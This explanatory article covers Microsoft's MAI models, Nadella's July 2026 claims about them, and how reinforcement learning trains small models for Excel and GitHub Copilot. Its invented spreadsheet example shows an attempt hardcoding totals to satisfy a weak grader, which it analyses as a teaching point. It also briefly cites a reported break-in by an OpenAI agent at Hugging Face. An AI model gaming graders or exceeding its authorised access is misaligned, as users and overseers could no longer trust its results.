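# Satya Nadella's July 2026 remarks on Microsoft's MAI models

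## What are Microsoft's MAI models, and why did it build them?

The MAI models are AI models that Microsoft builds in its Microsoft AI division. Between them they write text and code, make and edit images, transcribe speech and read text aloud. Microsoft started building them fairly late. For several years it had sold AI assistants that ran on models from other companies, first OpenAI and later also its rival Anthropic. In late July 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that MAI models could do much of that work inside Microsoft's products for less money.

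### Models, harnesses, evals and Copilots

A language model uses a huge set of numbers, called parameters, to compute what text is likely to come after a given stretch of text. Training determines these numbers. The model handles text in tokens, each about the size of a short word or a piece of a long one, and suppliers mostly charge by the token. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the moment. For Microsoft, a third-party model is one that it uses but another company built.

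A model on its own can't open a file or run a program. The software around it, called the harness, does that. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a bug. The harness sends the model the request, some standing instructions and the relevant files. The model might return a command to run the tests. The harness runs them and sends back the result, and the loop continues until the tests pass or somebody stops it. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella*, an interview from Microsoft's Build conference in June 2026, Nadella similarly described a harness as a loop across models, data and tools.

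Engineers compare how well models do a job by running them through an eval, a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Some evals are public, such as the benchmarks that companies quote when they launch a model. Others are private to one company and test the kind of work it does. Nadella told Latent Space that developers can now max out all the public evals, and that a company's private evals may be its biggest piece of intellectual property.

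The products at issue all have Copilot in their names, which makes them easy to confuse. GitHub Copilot is an assistant for programmers that suggests, writes and edits code. Nadella said on Microsoft's earnings call of 28 January 2026 that it had 4.7 million paid subscribers. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid add-on for office workers that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and can draw on an organisation's own mail, documents and meetings. By the earnings call of 29 April 2026, it had more than 20 million paid seats. Copilot Chat is a simpler chat assistant that Microsoft 365 business customers can use without the add-on. It has several times as many users as Microsoft 365 Copilot has paid seats. Every question to any of these products uses tokens, and Microsoft has to pay for the computing involved.

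### From OpenAI's models to its own

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. Nadella told Latent Space that he was drawn in by research on scaling laws, roughly the finding that models improve predictably with more computing power. He said the partnership came about when OpenAI proposed to use a great deal of computing power on transformers, the network design behind today's language models. Microsoft gained the right to build products on the resulting technology, but it also became dependent on OpenAI. According to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*, Microsoft later spent a year visibly trying to reduce that dependence. In January 2026, Nadella still counted running OpenAI models for the Copilots among Microsoft's highest-volume workloads.

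One way for Microsoft to depend less on OpenAI was to add a second supplier. During 2025 it brought Anthropic's Claude models into Microsoft 365 Copilot, where they powered features such as the Researcher agent alongside OpenAI's models. It also sold Claude through Foundry, its cloud service for choosing, adapting and running models. By January 2026, more than 1,500 Foundry customers had used both Anthropic and OpenAI models.

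Microsoft could also build its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, joined in March 2024 to run Microsoft AI, but the company's contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most human work at least as well as people) on its own. A new agreement removed that restriction on 28 October 2025. On Microsoft's earnings call the next day, Nadella said that under the new agreement Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032. Its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights would last until AGI or through 2030, and OpenAI had contracted to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

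The old contract can't have ruled out all model-building, because Nadella said on that same call that Microsoft already had MAI models for text, voice and images. He gave them one sentence of his prepared remarks, saying they had entered industry leaderboards near the top, before turning to Phi, an older Microsoft family of small models.

In his prepared remarks in January, Nadella didn't use the name MAI. He referred to "first-party models" that Microsoft was optimising for productivity, coding and security, and said that Maia 200, Microsoft's new AI chip, would run workloads for the company's "superintelligence team", which Suleyman leads.

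In April, by contrast, Nadella gave the models a financial purpose. They were to set Microsoft's Copilots apart from competitors and reduce the cost of goods sold (COGS), which is what a company spends directly on delivering its product. He said early signals showed gains in GPU efficiency (output per unit of AI-chip time) of 67% from the speech model MAI-Transcribe-1 and up to 260% from the image model MAI-Image-2. Both models were already on sale to outside developers, as *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1, MAI-Voice-1, and MAI-Image-2 in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) had announced on 2 April.

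Nadella didn't name the baseline for those percentages, and neither model writes text, so the percentages are weak evidence about the language models that do most of a Copilot's work. He then described other savings, from Microsoft's own engineering on top of OpenAI's technology. It's easy to see why cost had come up. The gross margin of Microsoft's cloud business was 68% in the October report, 67% in January and 66% in April, and each time the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed the decline to spending on AI.

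### The seven models of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced seven models at Build. In *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) introduced them as one family that would work across text, code, images and speech.

| Model | Purpose | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Reasoning, mathematics and coding | About 1 trillion parameters, 35 billion active |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | Quick, cheap coding help in GitHub Copilot | 137 billion parameters, 5 billion active |
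| MAI-Image-2.5 | Making and editing images | 20 billion parameters |
| MAI-Image-2.5 Flash | The same, for high volumes | None in the launch post |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 | Speech to text in 43 languages | None in the model card |
| MAI-Voice-2 | Text to speech in 15 languages | None in the launch post |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | Cheaper, faster speech for voice agents | None in the launch post |

The image and speech models do narrow jobs, and some went straight into products. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) lists PowerPoint and OneDrive among the places where the image model was available at launch. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 can transcribe an hour of audio in about 15 seconds, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026). Microsoft described the seventh model, MAI-Voice-2-Flash, as "coming soon" in June and released it later.

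MAI-Thinking-1, the flagship, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* describes it as the first Microsoft reasoning model that did not start from another developer's work. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), covers the design in detail. Microsoft first trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of text, using about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, and then on another 3.55 trillion with more science, mathematics and code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software or people grade the attempts, and training shifts the model towards what scored well. The model can take in 256,000 tokens at a time, or a document of around 600 pages.

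The table lists two sizes because the model is a mixture of experts. Half of its layers each contain 512 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks 8 of them to process each token. So only about 35 billion of the trillion parameters are used for any one token. Microsoft calls the model medium-sized because the amount of computation per token depends on the smaller number, but the servers still have to hold all one trillion parameters in memory.

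Active parameter counts are easy to mistake for totals. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison did this at first and marvelled at how tiny the models were, then published a correction (Willison, 2026). Listeners to Suleyman's keynote could easily make the same mistake. He credits MAI-Code-1-Flash with "just 5B parameters" in the transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), but that is the active count, and the model has 137 billion parameters in total.

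At launch, only selected partners could use MAI-Thinking-1. It reached public preview on Foundry on 12 August, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). That was two weeks after the July earnings call on which Nadella promoted the MAI family.

MAI-Code-1-Flash reached users much sooner. GitHub (2026) described it as a "small-tier" model for lightweight coding and began rolling it out on 2 June to individual plans, from the free one to the most expensive. It went first to roughly a tenth of individual users, some of whom could choose it from a menu, while others got it through automatic model selection. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) compares it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rather than with any frontier model.

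Microsoft trained MAI-Code-1-Flash inside the same harness that GitHub Copilot runs in production, so the model trained with the tools it would later use there. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Code-1-Flash model card* (2026) says the training started from a checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) of the flagship model, MAI-Thinking-1. The card doesn't explain how that checkpoint yielded a model with about a seventh of the parameters.

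### What "clean data lineage" means

At Build, Microsoft emphasized how it had trained the models nearly as much as what they could do. Suleyman promised developers a "clean and commercially licenced data lineage". That phrase contains two claims, that Microsoft didn't copy from other companies' models and that it had the rights to its training text.

Copying here means distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. This produces a capable model quickly and cheaply. Microsoft objects that the new model stays tied to the original's design choices and adapts badly to new situations. There is also a commercial reason to avoid distillation, since a business that wants to own and retrain a model will want to know that no third party has a claim on it.

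The documents support this claim for MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI kept model-written text out of the first and largest stage of training, tried to filter AI-generated pages out of its web data, and started reinforcement learning on a model that had never been trained on another model's worked examples of reasoning. Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), published in August, lists Microsoft's internal models as the only source of synthetic text used directly for training.

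Nadella then made the "zero distillation" claim slightly less clear. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, also from June, he told the analyst Ben Thompson that Microsoft avoids distillation while it improves its models through training. But he said that some of the performance gains come "at the very end" from "reverse knowledge distillation", which draws on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In that technique, the new model produces its own answers, and training pushes it towards those to which the teacher model gives a high probability. He didn't say which models he meant. He was probably talking about versions for Microsoft's own products and not the base models that it licenses to customers, but that is a guess. Documents support the "zero distillation" claim for MAI-Thinking-1, but it doesn't necessarily apply to every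 model that Microsoft runs.

The licensing claim held up much less well. Willison had wondered on launch day whether these might be the first generally useful coding models that didn't depend on an unlicensed dump of the web, but he learned from the technical report that they weren't. Microsoft had crawled about 1.2 trillion web pages, kept 794 billion after filtering, and added 24.2 billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* likewise complained that Microsoft does what every other AI company does, probably relies on the same contested "fair use" defence in copyright law, and markets the result as especially clean.

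Microsoft changed its wording within a week. The launch post as Suleyman updated it on 8 June calls the datasets "clean, traceable, and enterprise-grade", with no mention of licences in that passage. Further down the same page, the older sentence about not relying on "unlicensed or opaque data" is still there. The August data summary is franker. Under its headings Microsoft confirms that the training data includes copyrighted material, pages from its Bing crawler, and conversations from the consumer version of Copilot, unless the user had opted out. (The conversations served as prompts and context for practice, and not as model answers to imitate.)

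So "clean" means less than the keynote implied. Microsoft processed all the data itself, honoured websites' requests not to be crawled, left out known piracy sites and bought some datasets under contract. Microsoft can presumably trace what data it used, but its customers can't because it hasn't disclosed the full list of datasets and suppliers.

### Nadella's reasons

Although Microsoft can use OpenAI's technology until 2032, Nadella wanted models that it could license and that companies could keep training on their own data. This was the first reason he gave Stratechery for building the MAI models, and he agreed when Thompson suggested that only they allowed such deep customisation. It reflects his expectation that every firm will own some AI capability, which he calls token capital, alongside the skills of its staff. Two frontier models would be enough, he said, if there were only ever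 going to be two firms in the world. He thinks there will be at least as many firms as today, and that they will need more than access to somebody else's model.

Efficiency was another reason. Nadella cited a demonstration with Land O'Lakes, an American farm cooperative, from that day's keynote. A model with 5 billion parameters replaced one with 500 billion and, he said, delivered the same outcome. Customers used to pay a flat price per user for software and had little reason to care how much computing it used. Nadella argued that everyone will optimise once they pay for what they use.

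Nadella also linked the models to Microsoft's chips, arguing that a company shouldn't design AI chips unless it also builds a model, because the large savings come from designing the two together. Suleyman said in his keynote that MAI models delivered 1.4 times the performance per watt when they ran on Maia 200.

Nadella was less direct about Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, which was in the background throughout the conversation. When Thompson remarked that time was running out on Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology, Nadella replied that "there's five years of it". When Thompson asked whether Microsoft had become complacent by handing so much over to its partner, Nadella didn't quite deny it. He talked about how many more competitors there were now and said he was glad to have made the bet. Suleyman was more direct in the launch post, writing that the work was about "long term self-sufficiency"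 for Microsoft and its partners.

Nadella gave investors and developers different reasons for building the models. In April he told investors that the models would cut costs, and in June he told developers that they could customize the models. Both reasons can be true, but a cheaper model inside Excel saves Microsoft money even if no customer retrains one. Nadella returned to the cost argument in July.

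## What did Nadella say in July 2026, and where?

Nadella made the case for the MAI models twice in late July 2026. On 23 July he posted an essay on X called "Frontier Diffusion & Control", and on 29 July he spoke on Microsoft's earnings call for its fiscal fourth quarter (April to June). The essay and his remarks on the call overlap a good deal, but he named different products each time and described the results in different words.

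Microsoft published other posts on the same two days, and their lines are easy to misattribute to Nadella. On 23 July, Microsoft AI released one post about its models in GitHub Copilot and Excel and another announcing new image and speech models. The slogan "Microsoft products, powered by Microsoft models" comes from the second post, not from Nadella. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches new in-house AI models it says cut costs* covered both posts along with Nadella's essay, but it dated the launch to Wednesday, a day too early. On the day of the earnings call, Suleyman published Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier*, about getting more performance per token and per dollar.

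### The essay of 23 July

Nadella began his argument with the cost of running AI, writing that software now has "real marginal cost for the first time" and asking how the benefits of frontier models could still reach everybody. Marginal cost is the cost of serving one more use. State of AI's *Microsoft Is Reducing Its Dependence on Frontier Models* (2026) explains that another copy of Office costs Microsoft almost nothing, whereas every token costs money. "For the first time" is a bit strong, since online software has always needed servers, but an answer from a language model takes far more computing than saving a document.

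His solution was to "optimize the cost-to-outcome frontier", according to ITPro's *‘We are now seeing MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models’*. "Frontier" here has its economic meaning, the best result anyone can get at each level of cost. Cost-to-outcome is the cost of a finished piece of work, which can differ a lot from the price of a token. For example, if one model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 20,000 tokens to fix a spreadsheet, the job costs 20 cents. If another charges only $4 per million but makes so many mistakes that it needs 100,000 tokens, the same job costs 40 cents. So Nadella told companies to pick the right model for each task and to improve the context, skills, tools and harness around it, since these affect how many tokens a job takes.

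He then wrote that Microsoft could now "take saturated frontier capabilities" and deliver them more cheaply, using its own models tuned for its busiest products. A capability is saturated, roughly, when many models can do well enough what only the best models could do before. VentureBeat's example is reformatting a spreadsheet column. Paying for the most capable model gains the user very little on a task like that. Nadella wrote that Microsoft would keep using frontier models for "frontier needs", and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were still part of its "orchestration system", the software that routes each request to a model.

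Nadella's boldest claim in the essay was that Microsoft was seeing MAI models "outperform general-purpose frontier models in many use-cases" with a fraction of the tokens. He didn't name a product or a competing model there, or say how large the lead was. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026), published the same day, gives two more modest examples, and neither shows an MAI model beating a general-purpose frontier model on quality. It reports that the MAI model in Excel was "on par" with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks, and it compares the one in GitHub Copilot with other small models.

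Nadella also wrote that there were "promising early results" inside Microsoft's products. ITPro lists these products as GitHub Copilot, Outlook and other Microsoft 365 services. State of AI and an article on the French site Developpez.com, *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*, list GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook. All three list Copilot Chat and PowerPoint as the next products.

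The exception is Outlook, which Microsoft AI's post of the same day lists with Copilot Chat and PowerPoint among the products to which the team was "currently extending" its training method. Microsoft may have had encouraging test results in Outlook but no model in live use there yet. That would fit both descriptions, though neither Nadella nor Microsoft AI said so.

The rest of the essay was advice to other companies. Nadella wanted a firm's evals to keep improving "even when any given model has been removed". If a supplier withdrew a model, the firm should still have its test sets, harness and stored context, and be able to keep improving its product with a different model. He called Microsoft's approach a template for every other software company and enterprise. This was also a sales pitch, since Microsoft sells the tools for that approach through Foundry.

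### The earnings call of 29 July

The MAI models were a small part of a very good quarter for Microsoft. Revenue rose 18% to $90 billion, and Azure grew 43%. (The headline of Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* gives the full-year growth rate as the quarter's.) Profit was $35.8 billion, including a $3.2 billion gain on Microsoft's stake in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). An early version of the Associated Press story, on ABC News (2026), reported the shares up nearly 3% in after-hours trading. The evening update, Huamani's *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue* (2026), put the rise at about 9%. Euronews' *Microsoft posts record profit on AI growth but Meta disappoints* (2026) put it at 10% the next day, and the headline of Windows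 Central's later *Microsoft stock price rips on earnings* put it at 18% in a week. Reporters credited Azure and restraint on spending. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) named both in its headline, and Huamani noted that Microsoft had left its 2026 investment plans unchanged while competitors kept raising theirs. Huamani also quoted analysts on Copilot's growth but didn't mention the MAI models.

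Nadella discussed the models early in his prepared remarks, in a passage that began "It starts with model choice." According to the official transcript from Microsoft (2026), he said that customers want the right model for each task, and that Foundry's catalogue held more than 11,000 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and "our own MAI family". The number of customers building with models from more than one provider had grown fivefold since January. On the April call, Nadella had listed the choices as "OpenAI, Anthropic, open source, and more" and mentioned Microsoft's own models separately, according to Microsoft's transcript of that call.

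He then said that Microsoft was building "a new model system", in which the harness, context, memory and action space are separate from any one family of models. The action space is what a model can do through its harness, such as running a command or editing a cell. The separation was meant to lower the cost of each outcome, and Nadella said it also helped with business continuity, "because every model is substitutable". This is the essay's argument about model independence, reworded for investors.

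"This is the system we are using in our products, with great results," he went on. Six days earlier, the results had been described as "promising" and "early". Very little had changed in between, as Microsoft had already published on 23 July the results he gave for GitHub Copilot, Excel, PowerPoint and Dynamics 365 (its business software for sales and customer service). The new result was for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, a security model that Microsoft released the week of the call.

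Nadella also left out some details that were in the written posts. He said that MAI-Code-1-Flash had achieved "higher code acceptance rates" in GitHub Copilot, meaning that programmers kept more of its suggestions, but he didn't say higher than what. Microsoft AI had compared it with two small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nadella's sentence ended by mentioning "frontier capabilities from OpenAI and Anthropic", so a listener could easily have assumed that the comparison was with those companies' frontier models. He also said that MAI-Code-1-Flash was the model running in Excel, but Excel uses a version that Microsoft trained further on spreadsheet work.

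### The analysts' questions

Six analysts asked questions, and two of them brought Nadella back to the subject. The first, Karl Keirstead of UBS, asked him to say more about model choice and protecting companies' intellectual property. Keirstead then asked how much traction open and custom models might get, and how Microsoft would benefit given its large exposure to frontier labs.

Nadella barely addressed the question about traction. He said there would be a mix of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones. Most of his answer was about design. He said that any model is "swappable" at any time if a company keeps its harness, memory and context outside the model. He told customers to keep using frontier models, preferably several, to use cheap models for what those do well, and to train their own when they don't want an outside model. He said that Copilot, GitHub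 Copilot and Security Copilot all work this way. His answer covered how Microsoft builds these products but not how much of their work the MAI models do.

In his remarks about intellectual property, he returned to a mid-July warning, separate from the essay, that companies were "paying twice" for AI by also handing over their data. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, explained how Microsoft would benefit. She said that demand for Azure was growing whichever model customers chose, and that the infrastructure was "pretty fungible", meaning the same data centres can serve any model.

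Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank asked about cybersecurity, and Nadella steered his answer back to "the first question that was asked". He said that in Microsoft's security system MAI-Cyber-1-Flash does 90% of the tasks and a frontier model does the other 10%. In his prepared remarks he had credited the combination with "better performance" than Mythos, a much larger Anthropic model, but here he called it "Mythos-level performance". Both phrases describe the combination, so we can't tell from either how MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone compares with Mythos.

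In the last question, Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs asked Hood about the return on capital spending. Hood listed "model diversification" among the ways to improve margins. This was the plainest statement on the call that a wider choice of models would help Microsoft's profits. Nadella had stressed Microsoft's costs in April, but in July he mostly talked about the cost of an outcome, which could be the customer's cost or Microsoft's.

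### Each claim and its occasion

| Claim | Occasion | Product named |
|---|---|---|
| MAI models outperform general-purpose frontier models in many uses | Essay | None |
| Microsoft is starting to send work to MAI models where they match or outperform the alternatives | Essay | Microsoft's own products in general |
| Early results are promising | Essay | GitHub Copilot, Excel, Outlook |
| The same approach comes next to other products | Essay | Copilot Chat, PowerPoint |
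| Every model is substitutable | Call | Microsoft's products in general |
| Programmers accept more of the model's code, and it uses fewer tokens | Call | GitHub Copilot |
| Quality is comparable to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, at lower cost | Call | Excel |
| Performance is better than that of Mythos, at lower cost, when the model works inside Microsoft's harness | Call | Microsoft's security system |
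| A speech model reduces GPU costs | Call | Dynamics 365 |
| An image model reduces GPU costs | Call | PowerPoint |

On the call, Nadella mentioned Outlook only as a comparison, saying that people now use Copilot about as much each week as they use Outlook and Teams. He gave no MAI result for Outlook. He also didn't name Copilot Chat as the next product to get MAI models. That plan comes from the essay and Microsoft AI's post.

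The essay and the call referred to different jobs in PowerPoint, which is why the essay treated PowerPoint as a product still to come and the call treated it as a success. On the call Nadella was talking about MAI-Image-2.5, which was already producing images in PowerPoint. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* specifies that the model does "image-to-image" work there, altering a picture the user supplies. The plan in the essay was presumably to train a language model to work in PowerPoint, as one already did in Excel. Microsoft hadn't reported any results for that.

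### "Match or beat" and other mistakes

Nadella wrote in the essay that Microsoft was beginning to route traffic to MAI "whenever our models match or outperform frontier alternatives". The claim that MAI models "match or beat" other companies' models is most likely a paraphrase of this, and he didn't say it on the call. State of AI had already paraphrased the line as "matches or beats" on the day the essay came out.

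Swapping "outperform" for "beat" doesn't change the meaning, but dropping "whenever" turns a rule for deciding which model gets a request into a general judgment of the models. The rule would hold whether MAI models qualified for a twentieth of the traffic or nearly all of it. Nadella did make a broad claim about quality in the essay, in a separate sentence about "many use-cases".

Another common mistake is to confuse the MAI models with Maia 200, Microsoft's AI chip. *MSFT Q4'26 Conference Call Notes* (Earnings Call Intelligence, 2026) credits the models with "30% better performance per dollar than latest GPUs". Nadella said that about the chip, which he compared with the newest hardware in Microsoft's data centres. He added that the chip runs OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's. He also repeated a figure that Suleyman had announced in June, a 40% gain in performance per watt for MAI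 models running on the chip. Silicon Canals reported both numbers correctly.

The same notes join two of Nadella's sentences with an ellipsis, making him seem to say that designing models and chips together raised code acceptance rates. In the transcript, those remarks are several sentences apart, and the second is about GitHub Copilot.

VentureBeat's headline describes the largest saving as "versus OpenAI". That figure is for speech in Dynamics 365, and the article doesn't name the model Microsoft used for comparison. It names an OpenAI model only for the smaller saving, on images in PowerPoint.

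Some reports also make Nadella sound more hostile to OpenAI than he was. He cited "the Hugging Face incident" as a reason not to depend on one model, but didn't mention OpenAI in connection with it. Fortune (2026) reported that he was citing a break-in by an OpenAI agent at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and CRN's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Touts AI Model Choice, Resilience* gave much the same account. Silicon Canals noted that he never called OpenAI or Anthropic a threat.

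According to the headline on Developpez.com, Microsoft is replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in GitHub Copilot, Excel and Outlook. That goes further than Nadella did. He had written only that Microsoft was "beginning" to move traffic, and on the call he pointed out that GitHub Copilot users still had both companies' models.

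## How can a small model match a larger one inside Excel or GitHub Copilot?

A small model can match a larger one inside a product, without matching its general ability, if it has been trained through thousands of attempts at the product's common tasks, using the product's own tools. Microsoft calls this kind of training hill-climbing because engineers repeat it until the model's eval scores climb to a target. In its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI calls everything the process needs, including data, graders, evals and safety tests, a "hill-climbing machine".

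### The training loop

Engineers start with a checkpoint of a general model, which must already be fairly competent because a model that fails every attempt gives training no successes to reinforce. They connect it to the harness it will use in the product and place it in a reinforcement learning environment (RLE), a simulated workplace that Suleyman compared to a gym in his June keynote for Microsoft AI. Each environment contains a task, a starting state such as a workbook or a folder of code, tools, and a grader that scores the result.

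The model then attempts the same task many times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. Microsoft made up to 128 attempts at each task when it trained MAI-Thinking-1. The training software compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The software adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all attempts at a task succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing from the task. Microsoft therefore discarded tasks on which fewer than 10% or more than 80% of the attempts earned any reward.

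For most of the training, Microsoft also penalized long answers, more heavily on tasks the model usually got right. The model learned to be brief on easy problems but could still think at length about hard ones. So the same training can raise quality and cut token use.

After a round of updates, engineers test the new checkpoint on the product's evals. The evals should use different tasks from those used in training, or a rising score might only mean the model has memorised the answers. The engineers can then add tasks, fix faulty graders or improve the harness before the next round.

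### An invented spreadsheet task

The following task is invented. Its tools resemble those in *Spreadsheet-RL* (Chi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), and its scoring rule follows the one in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026).

Suppose a workbook has an Orders sheet with 400 orders and a Summary sheet that lists four regions. The user asks for each region's 2025 sales, leaving out cancelled orders. The model can inspect cells, fill a formula into a range, delete rows and recalculate the workbook. The grader compares the four new totals with the correct ones and gives a quarter of a point for each match, but it gives zero if the model has changed anything on the Orders sheet. Two of the regions happen to have no cancelled orders. The model makes four attempts:

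| Attempt | What the model does | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fills in a formula that adds up orders by region, year and status | 1 | +0.90 |
| B | Fills in a similar formula but forgets about cancelled orders | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| C | Deletes the cancelled orders and adds up the rest | 0 | −1.51 |
| D | Works out the right totals and types them in as plain numbers | 1 | +0.90 |

Training would now encourage A and D equally. But D is a poor solution because its totals won't update when somebody corrects an order. A better grader would alter one valid order in each region, recalculate, and check that the totals had changed correctly. D would then score 0, and its advantage would drop to −0.90. Each advantage depends on the scores of the other attempts, so this small change to the grader would also affect what the model learns from the rest. B's advantage, for example, would rise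 to +0.30, although B is no better than before.

### From GitHub Copilot to Excel

Microsoft has described one case of putting the same model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, through this loop twice, first in GitHub Copilot and then in Excel. The model is derived from Microsoft's flagship, MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card*, which covers a successor from August, mentions a "compressed" checkpoint of MAI-Thinking-1 with 5 billion active parameters. Microsoft presumably compressed MAI-Thinking-1 in the same way to make MAI-Code-1-Flash.

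According to the original's model card, Microsoft AI first trained the model briefly on worked examples so it would follow instructions and formats reliably. It then gave the model about 2 million synthetic tasks, moving from simple to complex, and finished with reinforcement learning in more than 150,000 environments. During training, Microsoft AI tested checkpoints on software fixes, questions about codebases, and tasks adapted from real Copilot use.

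According to the report on MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft started with 102 million pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a shared codebase, and ended up with about 266,000 usable coding environments. In each one, the model gets the code as it was before somebody fixed a problem and tries to fix it. Hidden tests check whether the fix works, and other tests check that it hasn't broken anything. MAI-Code-1-Flash was probably trained on many of the same tasks.

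Microsoft then put the trained checkpoint into an Excel environment so it could learn spreadsheet tools and workflows. Microsoft AI's July post shows this stage as a flowchart of the same loop, with a grader and updated weights. The post doesn't give the number of tasks or explain what the grader checks.

Coding practice could help in Excel because an AI agent there works largely by writing code. *Building Agent Mode in Excel*, posted by a Microsoft employee under the name tmobrien (2025), describes an agent that plans a change, writes and runs code to make it, and looks at the result. In Command Line's *How Excel got agentic*, Mukul Singh, the Microsoft science director who worked on that agent, gives the example of a pivot table, which summarises other data and takes five to ten lines of code to create. Singh considers Excel a "low-resource" programming language, one with so little public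 code that models learn it badly. On that view, a coding model can already program but still needs to learn Excel's commands and conventions.

A small model may also have learned to recover from errors. Singh recalled that older models would repeat a failed pivot-table command or give up. OpenAI's o1 was the first that tried to fix the problem. A model trained on thousands of failing code tests has had a lot of practice at this.

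*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this kind of transfer, though in the opposite direction. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 363 office tasks, none of them in software engineering, and its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The model has 122 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, which makes it fairly close in size to MAI-Code-1-Flash. After training, the share of attempts in which it ran formal tests on its code nearly doubled. The researchers hypothesize that it had learned to keep track of goals and check its work.

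When Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on mathematics and science, the model also got better at coding and tool use, but training it on coding and tool use had no effect on its mathematics and science. Errors can also be harder to notice in spreadsheets than in code, because a wrong formula can return a plausible number, while a broken program often crashes or fails a test. Microsoft's 2025 Excel agent therefore wrote small checks before it acted, which tmobrien credits with double-digit gains in accuracy.

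### The published learning curve

Microsoft AI's July post includes one graph of the training, and it's unclear what the graph measures. The text above it describes a climb on "Excel evaluations", but according to the graph's alt text (its description for screen readers), the line shows pass rates on SWE-Bench, a family of coding benchmarks. Some points on the line are labeled "Code" and others "Excel". The pass rate starts below 72% and peaks at 86%.

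If every point is a SWE-Bench score, the graph shows how well the model codes, not how well it handles spreadsheets. If the "Excel" points come from an Excel eval, the line joins scores from two different tests, and the rise between them means very little. MAI-Code-1-Flash scores 71.6% on SWE-Bench Verified according to its model card, which fits the start of the line. A jump from there to 86% in coding would have been big news for a model of this size, and Microsoft didn't mention one, so I guess that the 86% is more likely a spreadsheet score.

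Neither reading shows that coding practice helped. To test that, Microsoft would have to train a second copy of the model in the same Excel environment without the GitHub Copilot stage and compare the two. The graph doesn't compare the model with GPT-5.6 either. Microsoft's claim that the models are "on par" in Excel rests on user feedback.

### Why a narrower job favours a small model

A model in Excel has to handle a much narrower range of requests than a general model, which might be asked about tax law, a poem or a broken database. It doesn't even need to memorise Excel's thousands of commands, because the harness can supply a short reference guide and a summary of the open workbook. Nadella told Latent Space that the aim is to find a "cognitive core". He didn't define the term, but it usually means a compact model that reasons well and looks up facts instead of storing them.

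Many steps of an agent's work are also repetitive. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems. A typical step is a single tool call in a fixed format, which a small model can learn.

*Spreadsheet-RL* is the closest published parallel to Microsoft's Excel training. Chi and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters in real Excel, using 5,928 tasks from a public help forum. The untrained model solved 12.0% of the 912 spreadsheet tasks in SpreadsheetBench. A harness designed for spreadsheets raised that to 15.6%, better tools to 19.3%, and reinforcement learning to 23.4%. So almost two-thirds of the improvement came from the harness and tools, which are software around the model.

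The trained model matched OpenAI's much larger o3, which had scored 23.3%. But o3 was an older model by then, and it was tested in LibreOffice rather than Excel. Microsoft's Excel agent, running on large reasoning models, had scored 57.2% in 2025. The small model therefore caught up with a general model that wasn't set up for Excel, but not with large models in a good Excel harness. MAI-Code-1-Flash is a stronger candidate because it has 137 billion parameters in total and has had far more training.

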